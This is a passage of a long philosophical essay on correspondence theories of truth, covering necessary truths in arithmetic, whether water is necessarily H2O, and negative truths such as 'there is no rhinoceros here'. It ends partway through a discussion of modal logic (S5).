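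Dropping the disjunction thesis wouldn't help with the leftovers, since they cause trouble without it. Restall's solution to both problems keeps the disjunction thesis but requires that a truthmaker's existence *relevantly* entail the truth. In ordinary logic, any statement entails every necessary truth. In relevant logic, the premise has to bear on the conclusion, so "the ice floe exists" doesn't entail that grass is green or not green. Simons (2000), in *Truth-Maker Optimalism*, also says that the principles of truthmaking need a relevant kind of entailment. This requires departing from standard logic, which, as Khlentzos notes, has no place for a requirement of relevance.

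People who think of correspondence as shared structure can avoid the collapse more easily. They never thought that guaranteeing a sentence's truth was enough to correspond to it. On their view, an ice floe doesn't correspond to "two plus two is four" because it has no parts that match "two", "four" or "plus".

### Davidson's one fact

Donald Davidson argued in 1969 that if true sentences correspond to facts at all, they all correspond to the same one. He relied on two assumptions. One is that logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same fact. The other is that we can replace a phrase for a thing with another phrase for the same thing without changing which fact the sentence corresponds to. His argument, with examples changed to fit the present topic, goes like this:

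1. Two plus two is four.
2. The thing that is Diogenes, and is such that two plus two is four, is the thing that is Diogenes.
3. The thing that is Diogenes, and is such that the Moon orbits the Earth, is the thing that is Diogenes.
4. The Moon orbits the Earth.

Sentences 1 and 2 are logically equivalent, assuming, as standard logic does, that the name "Diogenes" refers to someone. If two plus two is four, the long phrase in sentence 2 refers to Diogenes and the sentence is true. If it isn't, the phrase refers to nothing and the sentence is false. Sentences 3 and 4 are equivalent for the same reason, and sentence 3 only replaces one phrase for Diogenes in sentence 2 with another. So all four sentences correspond to one fact. The same argument works for any two truths, so there is only one fact for truths to correspond to. "Two plus two is four" would then correspond to reality, but only in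 the sense that every truth does.

Defenders of facts mostly reject the assumption that logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same fact. The fact that the Moon orbits the Earth has the Moon, the Earth and the relation of orbiting as its constituents. A logically equivalent sentence that mentions Diogenes corresponds to a different fact, if it corresponds to any, because Diogenes isn't one of those constituents. This reply comes naturally to anyone who thinks that correspondence is shared structure. Austin couldn't have used it, because he paired whole statements with states of affairs and denied that their parts had to match. He would have needed another way of telling facts apart.

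The assumption that logically equivalent truths correspond to the same fact is especially implausible for necessary truths. All truths of logic are logically equivalent to one another, so the assumption alone would make them all correspond to a single fact, without the step of the argument that involves Diogenes. Read rejects a related principle, that every proposition entails every necessary truth, and concludes that necessary truths differ in content.

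Some philosophers also question replacing one phrase with another. On Russell's theory of descriptions, a phrase like "the thing that is Diogenes and is such that the Moon orbits the Earth" contributes conditions to the sentence, not an object as a name would, and sentences 2 and 3 contain different conditions.

Davidson went on to say, in a passage Khlentzos quotes, that "no thing" makes sentences true. "My skin is warm" is true if and only if my skin is warm, and he saw no need to mention a fact. But direct correspondence doesn't require facts either, so Davidson wouldn't refute it even if he were right about them.

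### Does necessity explain truth?

In Simons's dialogue *Truth-Maker Optimalism*, one character asks why "2 + 2 = 4" should require a truthmaker when it is "unconditionally true". His opponent thinks that truths generally need truthmakers but is willing to make an exception for mathematics. The reasoning is that we look for a truthmaker to explain why a sentence is true when it could have been false, so there is nothing to explain if the sentence could not have been false.

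Read replies that "simply calling them necessary truths does not make them true." If a sentence must be true then it is true, but we can still ask why it must be. In the eighteenth century, people in Königsberg wondered why nobody could find a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. It would be correct to answer that no such walk was possible, but that wouldn't explain why. Leonhard Euler explained it. Except where a walk starts or finishes, the walker leaves a piece of land as often as they arrive on it, and so uses its bridges in pairs. At most two pieces of land can therefore have an odd number of bridges, but in Königsberg all four did.

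Khlentzos's more striking example is the Banach–Tarski theorem, which says that a solid ball can be divided into a finite number of pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Anyone who hears this wants to know how it can be true, and mathematicians usually answer by appealing to the existence of a choice function, which selects one member from each set in a collection of non-empty sets. This looks like the kind of answer a truthmaker theorist wants, because it cites something whose existence makes the theorem true. Khlentzos asks why the theorist should decline to give a truthmaker here. Still, he thinks it is safer to demand truthmakers only for contingent truths, or only for truths that aren't analytic, because it isn't certain that sets exist.

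Read's argument refutes the claim that necessary truths need no explanation, but it doesn't show that they correspond to anything. Simons observes that a "reason" why something is true could be an entity in the world or another truth that explains it. Euler's explanation was another truth, about odd and even numbers. We could then ask what explains that truth, but nothing in the argument so far guarantees that we would ever reach an object.

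### Numbers or proofs

Platonists have a simple argument that numbers exist. There is a prime number between five and ten, and if that is true, then there is at least one number. One can resist this by denying that there is such a prime number, as Hartry Field does. He holds that mathematics is a useful fiction, so "two plus two is four" is true only in the way that "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is. One can also resist it by denying that "there is a prime number" means what it seems to mean.

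Paul Benacerraf explained in 1973 why neither platonism nor its rivals are comfortable. He compared two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

(A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3.) The sentences seem to have the same form, so we would expect the same account of truth to cover both. The sentence about cities is true because there are cities of the right kind, which suggests that the sentence about numbers is true because there are numbers of the right kind. But Benacerraf also thought that knowing about something requires a suitable causal connection with it. We can have one with cities, by visiting them or reading what other visitors wrote, but not with numbers as platonists describe them, because such numbers don't affect anything.

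If mathematical truth instead consists in having a proof, it is easy to explain how people know mathematical truths: they find proofs. But then truth is one thing for numbers and another for cities, and we need to explain why having a proof should count as being true. The dilemma is that the best account of mathematical truth seems to make mathematical knowledge impossible, while the accounts that easily explain knowledge don't seem to be accounts of truth.

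Few philosophers now accept a causal theory of knowledge as strict as the one Benacerraf used, but Field restated the problem without it in 1989. If platonists are right, mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly true, and that can't just be luck. Yet it is hard to explain when numbers have no influence on mathematicians. Mark Balaguer later proposed an answer for platonists. If there are so many abstract objects that every consistent mathematical theory describes some of them, then mathematicians only have to be good at recognising consistent theories. But then there are a great many candidates for the number two, and no obvious reason why "two" should name any one of them.

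Read chooses proofs. He holds that a proof exists necessarily if it exists at all, and that it makes its conclusion both true and necessary. The obvious objection comes from Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, with proofs we could check step by step, leaves some arithmetical truths without a proof. Read answers that the proofs which make things true don't have to be ones that anybody could check. He allows a rule with infinitely many premises: if 0 has some property, and 1 has it, and 2 has it, and so on without end, then every number has it. With this rule, every truth of elementary arithmetic has a proof. (Read admits that the rule isn't enough for stronger systems that generalise about all properties of numbers.)

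The answer works against Gödel, but Read loses the main advantage of proofs in Benacerraf's dilemma, which was that people can find and follow them. An infinite proof that nobody could write down is about as remote from us as a number is. It also isn't clear that Read has described correspondence. "Two plus two is four" doesn't seem to be about proofs, so even if a proof makes it true, none of its words refers to the proof or any part of it.

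### Counting apples

Arithmetic is also useful, which would be surprising if it had nothing to do with the world. Wright (2025), in *Reflections on Wittgenstein on the Normativity of Arithmetic*, notes that people normally take elementary arithmetic to be both necessary and "empirically predictive". If a bowl contains two red apples, two green apples and no others, we can predict that anyone who counts them carefully will get four. If someone gets three, we suspect that they miscounted or that an apple has gone missing, and we don't think to doubt the arithmetic. Shieh describes a similar example that Moore used in 1900. Moore said that when we infer from two chairs here and two chairs there that there are four in all, we presuppose that two plus two is four.

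"There are four apples in the bowl" is contingent, and it can correspond to reality without referring to numbers. In logical notation, we can restate it without the word "four": there are apples w, x, y and z in the bowl, no two of them are the same, and every apple in the bowl is one of them. So a defender of the contingency thesis can say that arithmetic is only a tool for getting from one description of the apples to another. Saying that the bowl holds two red apples, two green ones and no others already excludes every world where the total isn't four. This is easier to notice with small numbers than with large ones. Someone who has 17 crates of 24 apples has 408 apples, but most people need to multiply to find that out.

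The sentence "the number of apples in the bowl is two plus two" is harder to treat this way, because it is contingent but also appears to name numbers. On the direct account, it is true only if numbers exist. A defender of the contingency thesis would have to say that it means the same as "there are four apples in the bowl", or that it is true without corresponding directly. Either is possible, but the question remains why arithmetic is a tool that works so well, for chairs and planets as well as apples.

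Sher (2015), in *Truth as Composite Correspondence*, answers that arithmetic describes a real feature of the world, though indirectly. Each apple has the property of being an apple in the bowl, and that property has a further property, that exactly four things have it. Sher calls this a cardinality property, and one doesn't have to be a platonist to believe in it, since it belongs to the same world as the apples. She also calls it formal, meaning that it stays the same if we replace the objects one for one with others. If we swapped each apple for a pear, there would be exactly four pears in the bowl. By contrast, being a property that some humans have is not formal, because it doesn't survive swapping the humans for stones.

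One law of formal properties is that if exactly two things are F, exactly two things are G and nothing is both, then exactly four things are F or G. Arithmetic treats numbers as individual objects, so it doesn't look like a set of laws about properties of properties. Sher suggests that people may find it easier to reason about individuals, and so posit the numbers two and four to represent the cardinality properties, as an architect might use a small model to represent a large building. The word "two" then refers to the posited number and, through it, to the cardinality property. "Two plus two is four" is true because the law it represents holds. Sher calls this composite correspondence.

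The proposal deals with Benacerraf's worry about knowledge because, as Sher says, it is easier to explain how we can see that there are three books on a table than how we could see the number three. It also handles a puzzle Benacerraf raised in 1965. Mathematicians can identify numbers with sets in more than one way. Ernst Zermelo's version of two is {{∅}}, a set whose only member is the set containing the empty set, while John von Neumann's is {∅, {∅}}, which has two members. Both work equally well, so it seems arbitrary to say that either one is the number two. If numbers are only posits that represent cardinalities, we don't have to choose between them. In *David Armstrong on the Metaphysics of Mathematics*, Donaldson tentatively makes the related suggestion that mathematical truths have physical truthmakers even though mathematical objects aren't part of the physical world.

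Composite correspondence is indirect, since the objects that "two" and "four" seem to name don't have to be real. It is closer to the mediated kind that Barnard and Horgan describe. But according to Sher, Horgan allows only causal connections between language and the world, so he leaves out pure mathematics and treats it as true by our standards alone. Sher thinks that all truths, including those of logic and mathematics, correspond to reality in some way, a view she has since called correspondence-pluralism.

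Large numbers are the hardest case for her. If the universe contained only a trillion things, no property would belong to exactly a trillion and one things or to exactly a trillion and two, but these would still be different numbers. Sher responds that laws cover more than what actually exists. Formal laws hold with an especially strong kind of necessity, so they need what she calls a very large "counterfactual ontology" and apply to collections that could have existed as well as those that do. This seems right about laws, but it means that arithmetic corresponds partly to how many things there could have been. A philosopher who doubts that there are numbers may find it no easier to say where in reality those possibilities are.

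## "Water is H2O": a necessary truth found by experiment

A defender of the contingency thesis can answer counterexamples from arithmetic by denying that there are numbers, but this reply won't work for "water is H2O", because nobody can deny that there is water. Many philosophers think that this sentence is a necessary truth. If they are right, and it corresponds to reality, then the contingency thesis is false even if there are no abstract objects.

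Before about 1970, most English-speaking philosophers would have denied that "Water is H2O" could be a necessary truth. Chemists had to do experiments to find out what water consists of, and philosophers generally assumed that we can know necessary truths without observing anything. *Martha Kneale on Why Metaphysical Necessities Are Not A Priori* explains why this was a natural assumption. If necessity comes from the conventions of language, we can discover what is necessary by analysing our concepts, but if it comes from the things we talk about, that analysis may not be enough. The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in lectures at Princeton in 1970 that some necessary truths are knowable only through observation. Whether we need observation to know a truth is a fact about us, so it doesn't settle whether the truth is necessary, which depends on how things could have been.

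### The necessity of identity

The ancient Greeks had the name "Hesperus" for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star. It took observation to find out that both are the planet Venus. Kripke held that it is nevertheless necessary that Hesperus is Phosphorus. He relied on a general principle that Ruth Barcan Marcus had first proved in 1947, and which has a short proof:

1. Everything is necessarily identical with itself: □(x = x).
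2. If x and y are the same thing, then whatever is true of x is true of y.
3. By the first premise, it is true of x that it is necessarily identical with x.
4. So if x and y are the same thing, it is also true of y that it is necessarily identical with x: x = y → □(x = y).

Some true identity statements are contingent, though this argument may seem to rule that out. Eight is the number of planets in the solar system, but there could have been nine. Kripke answered that "the number of planets" picks out different numbers at different worlds, while a name picks out the same thing at every world where it picks out anything. He therefore called names rigid designators. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both rigid, so if they name the same planet, they do so at every world where it exists.

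David Lewis's counterpart theory offers a way to resist the proof. In his example of the clay statue, whether "could survive squashing" is true of a thing depends on what we call it, so the phrase doesn't express one fixed property. Neither does "is necessarily identical with x", so the proof's second premise doesn't apply to that phrase. Most philosophers have found it easier to accept the proof.

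### From planets to substances

Kripke and Hilary Putnam extended the idea to kinds of stuff. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. He held that this liquid isn't water, because we use "water" for the substance we have on Earth. Putnam concluded in 1973 that once we have discovered that water is H2O, "nothing counts as a possible world in which water isn't H2O" (quoted in Salmon, *How Things Have to Be*).

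The necessity of identity isn't enough to show that water had to contain hydrogen. If "H2O" is just another name for water, as "Phosphorus" is for Hesperus, then water is necessarily H2O only in the sense that water is necessarily itself. If "H2O" instead describes a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, we need some reason to think that the description fits water in every possible world.

Salmon reconstructs Putnam's reasoning roughly as follows, taking a glass of water as the sample:

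1. At any world, something is water if and only if it is the same substance there as the liquid in this glass actually is.
2. The liquid in this glass consists of two parts hydrogen and one part oxygen.
3. If any sample of a substance has a certain chemical composition, then necessarily every sample of that substance has it.
4. So necessarily, all water consists of two parts hydrogen and one part oxygen.

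The first premise is about the meaning of "water", the second comes from chemistry, and the third is a claim about what substances are like in every possible world. Someone could accept Putnam's theory of meaning without accepting the third premise. Salmon uses the word "earthliquid", short for "the liquid that covers most of the Earth's surface", to show that the theory alone doesn't establish the necessity. We know by observation that water is earthliquid, but this isn't necessary, because methane could have covered the Earth instead. The third premise is needed to explain why water's composition is different. Tahko, in *Soames's Deflationism About Modality*, also traces the necessity to what we believe about substances.

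Penelope Mackie and Scott Soames suggest that we don't need the third premise if "water" applies, in any possible world, to whatever has the composition or the explanatory properties of our samples. Salmon objects that this gives the word a new meaning. If we introduced the word "waterchemistry" for whatever chemical composition our samples have, it would be trivial that anything with waterchemistry is H2O. But that would leave open whether water could have lacked waterchemistry. In 2011, Putnam agreed with Salmon that his own theory of reference doesn't yield any substantial claim about essences.

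### Essence or convention

Realists about essence think that the third premise is true because of what substances are. Water's composition explains why it freezes, boils and dissolves salt as it does, so it is plausible that a liquid with a different composition would be a different substance. But no experiment could test this claim, because chemists can't analyse samples from other possible worlds.

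Kripke and Putnam relied on judgments about imagined cases such as Twin Earth, and these judgments are less uniform than philosophers had assumed. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe found in four studies that people have two criteria for belonging to a category, one based on superficial features and the other on deeper causal properties. The liquid on Twin Earth is water by the first criterion but not by the second.

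Alan Sidelle thinks the necessity comes from us. His dissertation, *Necessity and Essence* (1986), rejects the view that claims about necessity are true by corresponding to an independent reality. As the philosophy blog Sprachlogik (2013) explains, Sidelle derives "necessarily, water is H2O" from the empirical claim that water is H2O and a second claim, which we can know without observation, that if water is H2O, then it is necessarily H2O. For Sidelle, the second claim reflects a convention about how to use "water" when we describe other possibilities.

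In one of Salmon's examples, we introduce "X-colour" as a name for whatever colour a certain object actually is, and then discover that the object is blue. It follows that it is a necessary truth that anything X-coloured is blue. We needed observation to find this out, but nobody would say we had discovered a deep fact about the essence of X-colour. Sidelle thinks "water" works in much the same way.

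A common objection to conventionalism, that water might not have been necessarily H2O if our conventions had been different, isn't very convincing. As with "four" in arithmetic, using "water" differently would only have changed which claim we make with the sentence. Stephen Yablo made a better objection in 1992. Even if we have a rule that ties "water" to its composition, the rule may not produce the necessity. Perhaps substances have their compositions essentially, and our rule is a response to that. Sidelle's main answer is that only conventionalism explains how we know what is necessary. This resembles Field's problem about numbers, since essences that made a difference only at other worlds would have no influence on our beliefs. *Conventionalism* (Livingstone-Banks and Sidelle, 2024) defends the view against other objections.

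The dispute is about "necessarily, water is H2O", not "water is H2O". A conventionalist can agree that rivers contained hydrogen and oxygen long before there were any conventions. So "water is H2O" could correspond to reality even if our conventions make it necessary, and it would then be a counterexample to the contingency thesis. A defender of the thesis might reply that chemists discovered only a contingent truth, that the liquid in our rivers is H2O. But if the composition of that liquid is enough for the contingent sentence to correspond to reality, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also be enough for "water is H2O".

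### What a glass of water contains

All of this assumes that water is H2O. Many people take the sentence to mean that water consists of H2O molecules, but pure water also contains other particles. Now and then a hydrogen nucleus, which is a single proton, passes from one molecule to another and leaves two ions, hydronium and hydroxide:

2 H2O ⇌ H3O⁺ + OH⁻

According to Purdue University's *Water, Acids, and Bases*, a litre of pure water at 25 °C contains 55.35 moles of H2O molecules and 0.0000001 moles of each ion. That is one hydronium ion for about 554 million molecules, or about 15 quadrillion hydronium ions in a quarter-litre glass. Water Structure and Science's *Hydrogen ions* describes these short-lived ions as flickering clusters, in which a proton can shift between neighbouring molecules in less than a tenth of a trillionth of a second.

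Hendry (2006), in *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds*, points out that water conducts electricity because of its ions, so if the ions were impurities, what chemists measure as the conductivity of water would belong to a solution of impurities. H2O molecules also attract one another and link up into larger structures similar to ice. If those structures were impurities too, freezing would turn water into a different substance.

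Needham (2000), in *What is water?*, concludes that microscopic structure isn't what makes something water. The mixture of particles changes with the temperature and with whatever is dissolved in the water, and Needham thinks that we count all these mixtures as one substance because of how it behaves on a large scale. He appeals to a rule that Willard Gibbs discovered in the nineteenth century:

v = c − f + 2

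Here c is the number of substances in a system, f is the number of phases, such as solid, liquid and gas, and v is the number of quantities, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary independently while the system stays in equilibrium. For ice, liquid water and vapour together, v = 1 − 3 + 2 = 0, so the three can coexist only at 0.01 °C and a pressure of 4.58 millimetres of mercury. A single molecule has no temperature or freezing point, so Needham denies that it is water.

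He adds that if water is necessarily H2O, it also necessarily freezes at 0 °C under normal pressure, because there is no reason to consider microscopic features more essential than others. This is harder to accept, because it seems that water could have frozen at 1 °C if the laws of nature had been slightly different.

Hendry replies that the properties we use to identify water may not be what makes it water. The only way to make water is to create H2O molecules or bring them together. He compares the molecules to the eggs in a cake, which are ingredients even though they don't survive the baking. He proposes that water is the substance that forms when H2O molecules come together and interact, although some break up in the process. He admits that this may be too broad, because it doesn't specify how many molecules have to survive. The dispute continues in Häggqvist's *No, water (still) doesn't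 have a microstructural essence* (2022), which rejects a recent defence of the microscopic view, and Hendry's *Structure, essence and existence in chemistry* (2023), which argues for that view from the central role of structure in how chemists classify and explain.

Isotopes also complicate the claim that water is H2O. The hydrogen in heavy water is mostly deuterium, whose atoms have an extra neutron. Mixing heavy water with ordinary water produces a change in entropy that never occurs when we mix two quantities of the same substance, so by Needham's standard the two are different substances. Hendry thinks heavy water is water, because nuclear charge determines whether an atom is hydrogen, and deuterium has the same nuclear charge as ordinary hydrogen.

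Joseph LaPorte imagined scientists who leave Earth before anyone knows about isotopes and land on a planet with lakes of heavy water. They see that fish from Earth soon die in it and conclude that it isn't water. The scientists at home discover isotopes and decide that heavy water is water. LaPorte thinks neither group is mistaken, because the earlier use of the word "water" left the matter open. Hendry disagrees, because the methods Antoine Lavoisier used to prepare hydrogen in the eighteenth century collected atoms with a nuclear charge of one, whatever their weight. Nuclear charge also explains most of the chemical behaviour that interested Lavoisier. Hydrogen is an extreme case, since heavy water slows some metabolic processes six- or sevenfold, whereas the heavier common isotope of chlorine slows reactions by only about 1%.

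In *Water is not H2O*, Weisberg (2006) argues that there is no strict sense in which water is H2O, because no single chemical kind matches the ordinary word "water". What counts as water depends on the context, and chemists who need to be precise use more specific terms. That would make "water is H2O" a case of mediated rather than direct correspondence.

But Needham notes that the formula can simply represent the proportions of the elements, without any commitment to atoms, and the ions don't affect those proportions. A hydronium ion and a hydroxide ion together contain four hydrogen atoms and two oxygen atoms, just like the two molecules they came from. So pure water contains two hydrogen atoms for every oxygen atom, however many of its molecules have split. Water is the only compound with these proportions, but proportions don't identify every compound. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are both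 C2H6O, but ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −25 °C.

### How water became H2O

The formula took a long time to establish. Water contains eight grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. John Dalton, who published his atomic theory in 1808, gave water the formula HO and took an oxygen atom to be eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom. Amedeo Avogadro soon proposed H2O, which requires an oxygen atom to be sixteen times as heavy. Both proposals give the same ratio by weight, since 2:16 equals 1:8, so weighing couldn't decide between them. According to the University of Cambridge's *Is Water H20?*, most chemists at first rejected Avogadro's formula, and chemists took half a century to reach a consensus.

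Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, argues in *Is Water H2O?* (2012) that chemists reached the formula H2O when they found good ways of counting atoms in reactions where one element replaces another. For example, potassium drives half of the hydrogen out of water and leaves the other half in potassium hydroxide. That is easy to explain if each water molecule has two hydrogen atoms, but not if it has only one.

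Chang draws a pragmatist lesson from this history. In his view, "H2O" became established because chemists could rely on it in several practices, such as weighing, measuring volumes of gas and replacing one element with another. He thinks rival systems can succeed too. Granados Mateo, in *Is water H₂O?*, describes how eighteenth-century chemists obtained water by burning "inflammable air" in "dephlogisticated air". The result did not settle which of two descriptions was right. We would say that hydrogen had combined with oxygen. Supporters of phlogiston, a supposed principle of combustibility, could say that the first gas was water with added phlogiston and the second was water without its phlogiston, so that burning them together restored ordinary water.

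A realist can accept all this as an account of how chemists came to believe the formula, but ask why such different methods agreed on it. The obvious explanation is that water does contain two hydrogen atoms for every oxygen atom. Dalton's formula was useful for keeping track of weights, but it was wrong. Hendry, who wasn't writing about Chang, argues that chemists have been talking about the same element since Lavoisier introduced the word "oxygen", even though Lavoisier wrongly thought that all acids contain it. Later chemists corrected his theory of that element. Chang could answer that chemists adjusted their methods until the results agreed, but that doesn't explain why methods developed much later, such as the study of the light that water vapour absorbs, also point to two hydrogen atoms.

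The realist's answer supports the claim about proportions, but not the claim that water contains only H2O molecules. The second claim is a deliberate simplification, and it is false of every glass of water. It would be necessary if it were true, but the argument for its necessity assumes that our samples have that composition, so it can't show that they do. This is a problem for anyone who supports the necessity thesis on the grounds that necessary truths are exact and contingent ones are only roughly true. To find out whether "water is H2O" is exactly true, we have to look at the chemistry, as we would for a contingent claim about how much salt there is in the sea.

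## "There is no rhinoceros here" and "It could have rained": truths about what is not so

"Theaetetus is sitting" and "water is H2O" are both about things that exist. It is harder to find anything for "there is no rhinoceros here" to correspond to, because what matters to its truth is something missing. The example comes from Cambridge in 1911, when Russell asked Wittgenstein, who had just started attending his lectures, to admit that there was no rhinoceros in the room. Wittgenstein refused. (When Russell told the story later, the animal was a hippopotamus.)

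Almost everyone but Wittgenstein would agree that "There is no rhinoceros here" is true, but the things in the room don't make it true. The desks, the chairs and the two philosophers could all have been there with a rhinoceros as well, so their existence doesn't guarantee that there isn't one.

### Negative facts

Raphael Demos suggested in 1917 that a negative truth holds because of something positive that is incompatible with what it denies. On this view, there is no rhinoceros in the room because every part of it big enough for one is filled by other things, such as air and furniture, which can't occupy the same space as a rhinoceros. Russell replied that incompatibility is itself negative, since two states are incompatible when they can't both obtain. We would then need another positive fact to account for the incompatibility, and so on without end. Demos could stop the regress by treating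 incompatibilities as necessary truths that need no truthmakers. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, necessary truths of this kind seem to require as much of the world as contingent truths do. There may also be too few positive facts to account for every negative truth. An empty room with all the air pumped out would contain no rhinoceros, even though nothing in it would exclude one.

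Russell reluctantly concluded that there are negative facts. He recalled that when he argued for them at Harvard, it "nearly produced a riot". On this view, there being no rhinoceros in the room is as much a part of reality as the Moon's orbiting the Earth. (Russell would also have called it a general fact, because it concerns everything in the room. He believed in general facts too, but admitted that he didn't know how to analyse them.)

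There would have to be very many negative facts, since the room also lacks a walrus, a cello and so on. It is also unclear what their constituents are. The missing rhinoceros can't be one, because it doesn't exist. The room and the property of being a rhinoceros could be, but if there were a rhinoceros in the room, they would also be constituents of that fact. To tell the two facts apart, Russell seems to need a constituent for "not", but Wittgenstein's point about double negation is a good reason to doubt that "not" stands for anything.

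### One fact about everything

David Armstrong tried to replace all these negative facts with a single fact. Suppose that a desk, a chair and Russell are the only things in the room. Then a relation that Armstrong called totality holds between the three of them together and the property of being in the room. That relation couldn't hold if a rhinoceros were in the room too. Armstrong thought that, in the same way, a totality fact relates all the ordinary facts in the world together to the property of being an ordinary fact. This fact would guarantee that there are no other ordinary facts, and so would make every negative truth true, including that there is no rhinoceros here and that there are no unicorns.

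George Molnar objected that "these are all the facts" just means "there are no more facts", which is negative. Armstrong accepted this, so his account only reduces the number of negative facts to one. C. B. Martin thought one was not enough, because what makes it true that there is no oil in a car's engine is surely different from what makes it true that there are no dodos. Armstrong could use a separate totality fact for the contents of the engine, but then he would need a great many negative facts again.

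Another difficulty is that the totality fact is itself a fact, so we need a further totality fact that includes it, and another that includes that one. Armstrong replied that the further facts add nothing to reality because the existence of the first guarantees them all. In *Critical Notice* (1992), a review of Armstrong's theory of possibility, Lewis suggests that Armstrong must mean only that we don't need the further facts as truthmakers, though they would still exist.

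One might instead sort facts into levels and let each totality fact cover a single level. Khlentzos doubts that this can always be done consistently. In his example, the archangel Gabriel truly warns the damned that most of Lucifer's claims about Hell are lies, and Lucifer tells them, also truly, that everything Gabriel has just said about Hell is true. Gabriel's warning is about Lucifer's claims, so its truthmaker must be at a higher level than theirs. But Lucifer's remark is about Gabriel's claims, so its truthmaker must be at a higher level than Gabriel's.

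Lewis's main objection was that totality facts prevent other things from existing. Normally, one thing's existence doesn't prevent something entirely separate from existing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmaker Theory* gives the example of the Statue of Liberty, which can exist with or without the Eiffel Tower. But a totality fact rules out every rhinoceros that isn't included in it. This is especially awkward for Armstrong, because his theory of possibility relied on the principle that anything can coexist with anything else.

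Even if there is a totality fact, "there is no rhinoceros here" doesn't share its structure, because the sentence has no words for all the other facts in the universe. Armstrong may have found a truthmaker for the sentence, but not something it literally corresponds to.

### True because nothing corresponds

Logical atomism offers a cheaper answer. With a rule for "there is" added to the one for "not", it goes like this:

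1. "That is a rhinoceros" is true if and only if the thing the speaker is pointing to has the property of being a rhinoceros.
2. "There is a rhinoceros here" is true if and only if at least one thing here has that property.
3. "There is no rhinoceros here" is true if and only if "there is a rhinoceros here" is not true.

Only the simple sentence, "There is a rhinoceros here", has to correspond to something to be true. "There is no rhinoceros here" is true because nothing in the room meets the condition for the simple sentence. *Negative facts* (Oaklander 2005) describes a similar proposal, on which the absence of a positive fact is the basis of the negative truth but isn't a further fact.

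Martin objected that "nothing makes it true that there is a rhinoceros here" is another negative truth, so it can't explain how negative truths can be true without truthmakers. Lewis agreed that it explains little, but pointed out that the same applies to positive truths. Saying that "there is a cat" is true because there is a cat is no more informative.

The meaning of "not" gives a reason to exempt negative truths from needing truthmakers. It guarantees that a negative sentence is true whenever the positive one is false, and a positive sentence can be false simply because nothing makes it true. This reason doesn't depend on having failed to find truthmakers for negative truths, which Trenton Merricks thinks is the only reason people exempt them. He thinks they should stop demanding truthmakers for any truths.

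Mark Jago's objection is harder to answer. Suppose that Jo knows that there is no rhinoceros here. This seems to be a positive truth about Jo, so it should have a truthmaker. Nobody can know a falsehood, so whatever makes it true that Jo knows this must also guarantee that there is no rhinoceros here. But then something in the world guarantees an absence, which the recursive answer was supposed to avoid. A defender of the recursive answer can say that "Jo knows" is a compound claim about Jo's state of mind and the room, and that only the part about Jo needs a truthmaker. This is plausible, but philosophers have struggled to divide knowledge into a state of mind and other conditions.

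### Lewis's principle

Lewis thought that the demand for truthmakers was an overreaction to something correct, which is that truths have to be about things. He borrowed a slogan from John Bigelow, that truth is "supervenient on being", and gave it this meaning:

*If a proposition is true at one possible world and not at another, then either something exists at only one of those worlds, or some thing or things have a fundamental property, or stand in a fundamental relation, at only one of them.*

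A world with a rhinoceros in the room might contain an extra animal. But it might contain exactly the same things as the actual world, with one rhinoceros in Cambridge instead of at the zoo. The two worlds would then differ in how far the rhinoceros is from the desk, and Lewis counted distances as fundamental relations. Bigelow's own version of the principle allows only differences in what exists, so it would require some further entity, such as the fact that the rhinoceros is in the room.

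The word "fundamental" keeps the principle from being trivial. Without it, we could say the desk has the property of being such that there is no rhinoceros here, and then any difference in what is true would automatically be a difference in how things are.

With the restriction, the principle rules out some serious views, such as presentism, the view that only present things exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two worlds that are exactly alike now but had different pasts. In one, a certain radioactive atom decayed within its half-life and its neighbour didn't, and in the other, only the neighbour did. If only the present exists, the two worlds differ in what is true without differing in what there is or how it is.

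Lewis's principle compares whole worlds and doesn't match any sentence with a part of reality, so it isn't a version of the correspondence theory. It fits well with the recursive answer, which explains how the truth of "there is no rhinoceros here" depends on simpler sentences. Neither gives the sentence anything to correspond to, so the sentence is a contingent truth that doesn't literally correspond to reality. This is consistent with the contingency thesis, which doesn't imply that *all* contingent truths correspond.

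### A world with nothing in it

Suppose there could have been nothing at all, with no stars, no space and no facts. At that world, "nothing exists" would be true. (It wouldn't have to exist there to be true at it.)

Russell's negative facts can't account for the truth of "nothing exists" at an empty world, because the fact that nothing exists would be something. Armstrong's totality fact has the same problem, and it would also have no ordinary facts to collect. Both accounts therefore imply that there couldn't have been nothing, and Armstrong accepted that conclusion. The recursive answer allows an empty world. "Something exists" is false there because nothing there makes it true, so "nothing exists" is true. The empty world also satisfies Lewis's principle, because it lacks the Moon and everything else that exists at our world.

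Lewis didn't believe in the empty world. He thought a possible world is just the sum of the things in it, so it can't be empty in the way a bottle can. His principle covers the empty world only if we think of worlds differently, for example as consistent stories. As Lewis notes, his trick of renaming his cat provides truthmakers for every negative truth except that there is nothing at all, since the cat would have to be there.

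Thomas Baldwin argued in 1996 that there could have been no concrete things. He assumed that there could have been only a finite number of them, that each might not have existed, and that the absence of one never requires another to exist. We can then imagine removing them one at a time until none are left. Russell could accept this if facts aren't concrete, because the world Baldwin describes might still contain the fact that there are no concrete things. Platonists would say that it contains numbers. But neither Russell nor the Platonists could accept that there might have been nothing at all, and it seems strange that a theory of truth should settle that question.

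### "It could have rained"

Suppose it was dry in Athens yesterday. Someone who says "it could have rained" may mean that there were dark clouds overhead. That is a contingent claim about the weather, and it would have been false under a clear sky. Philosophers usually mean, more broadly, that it rained in some possible world, whatever the clouds were actually like.

In this broader sense, the claim is necessary according to S5, the standard logic for this kind of possibility. In S5, "possibly p" is true at a world if p is true at any world whatever. So if it rains at some world w, then "possibly it rains" is true at every world, and therefore necessary, because w is among the possibilities for all of them. In symbols, with ◇ for "possibly":

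◇p → □◇p

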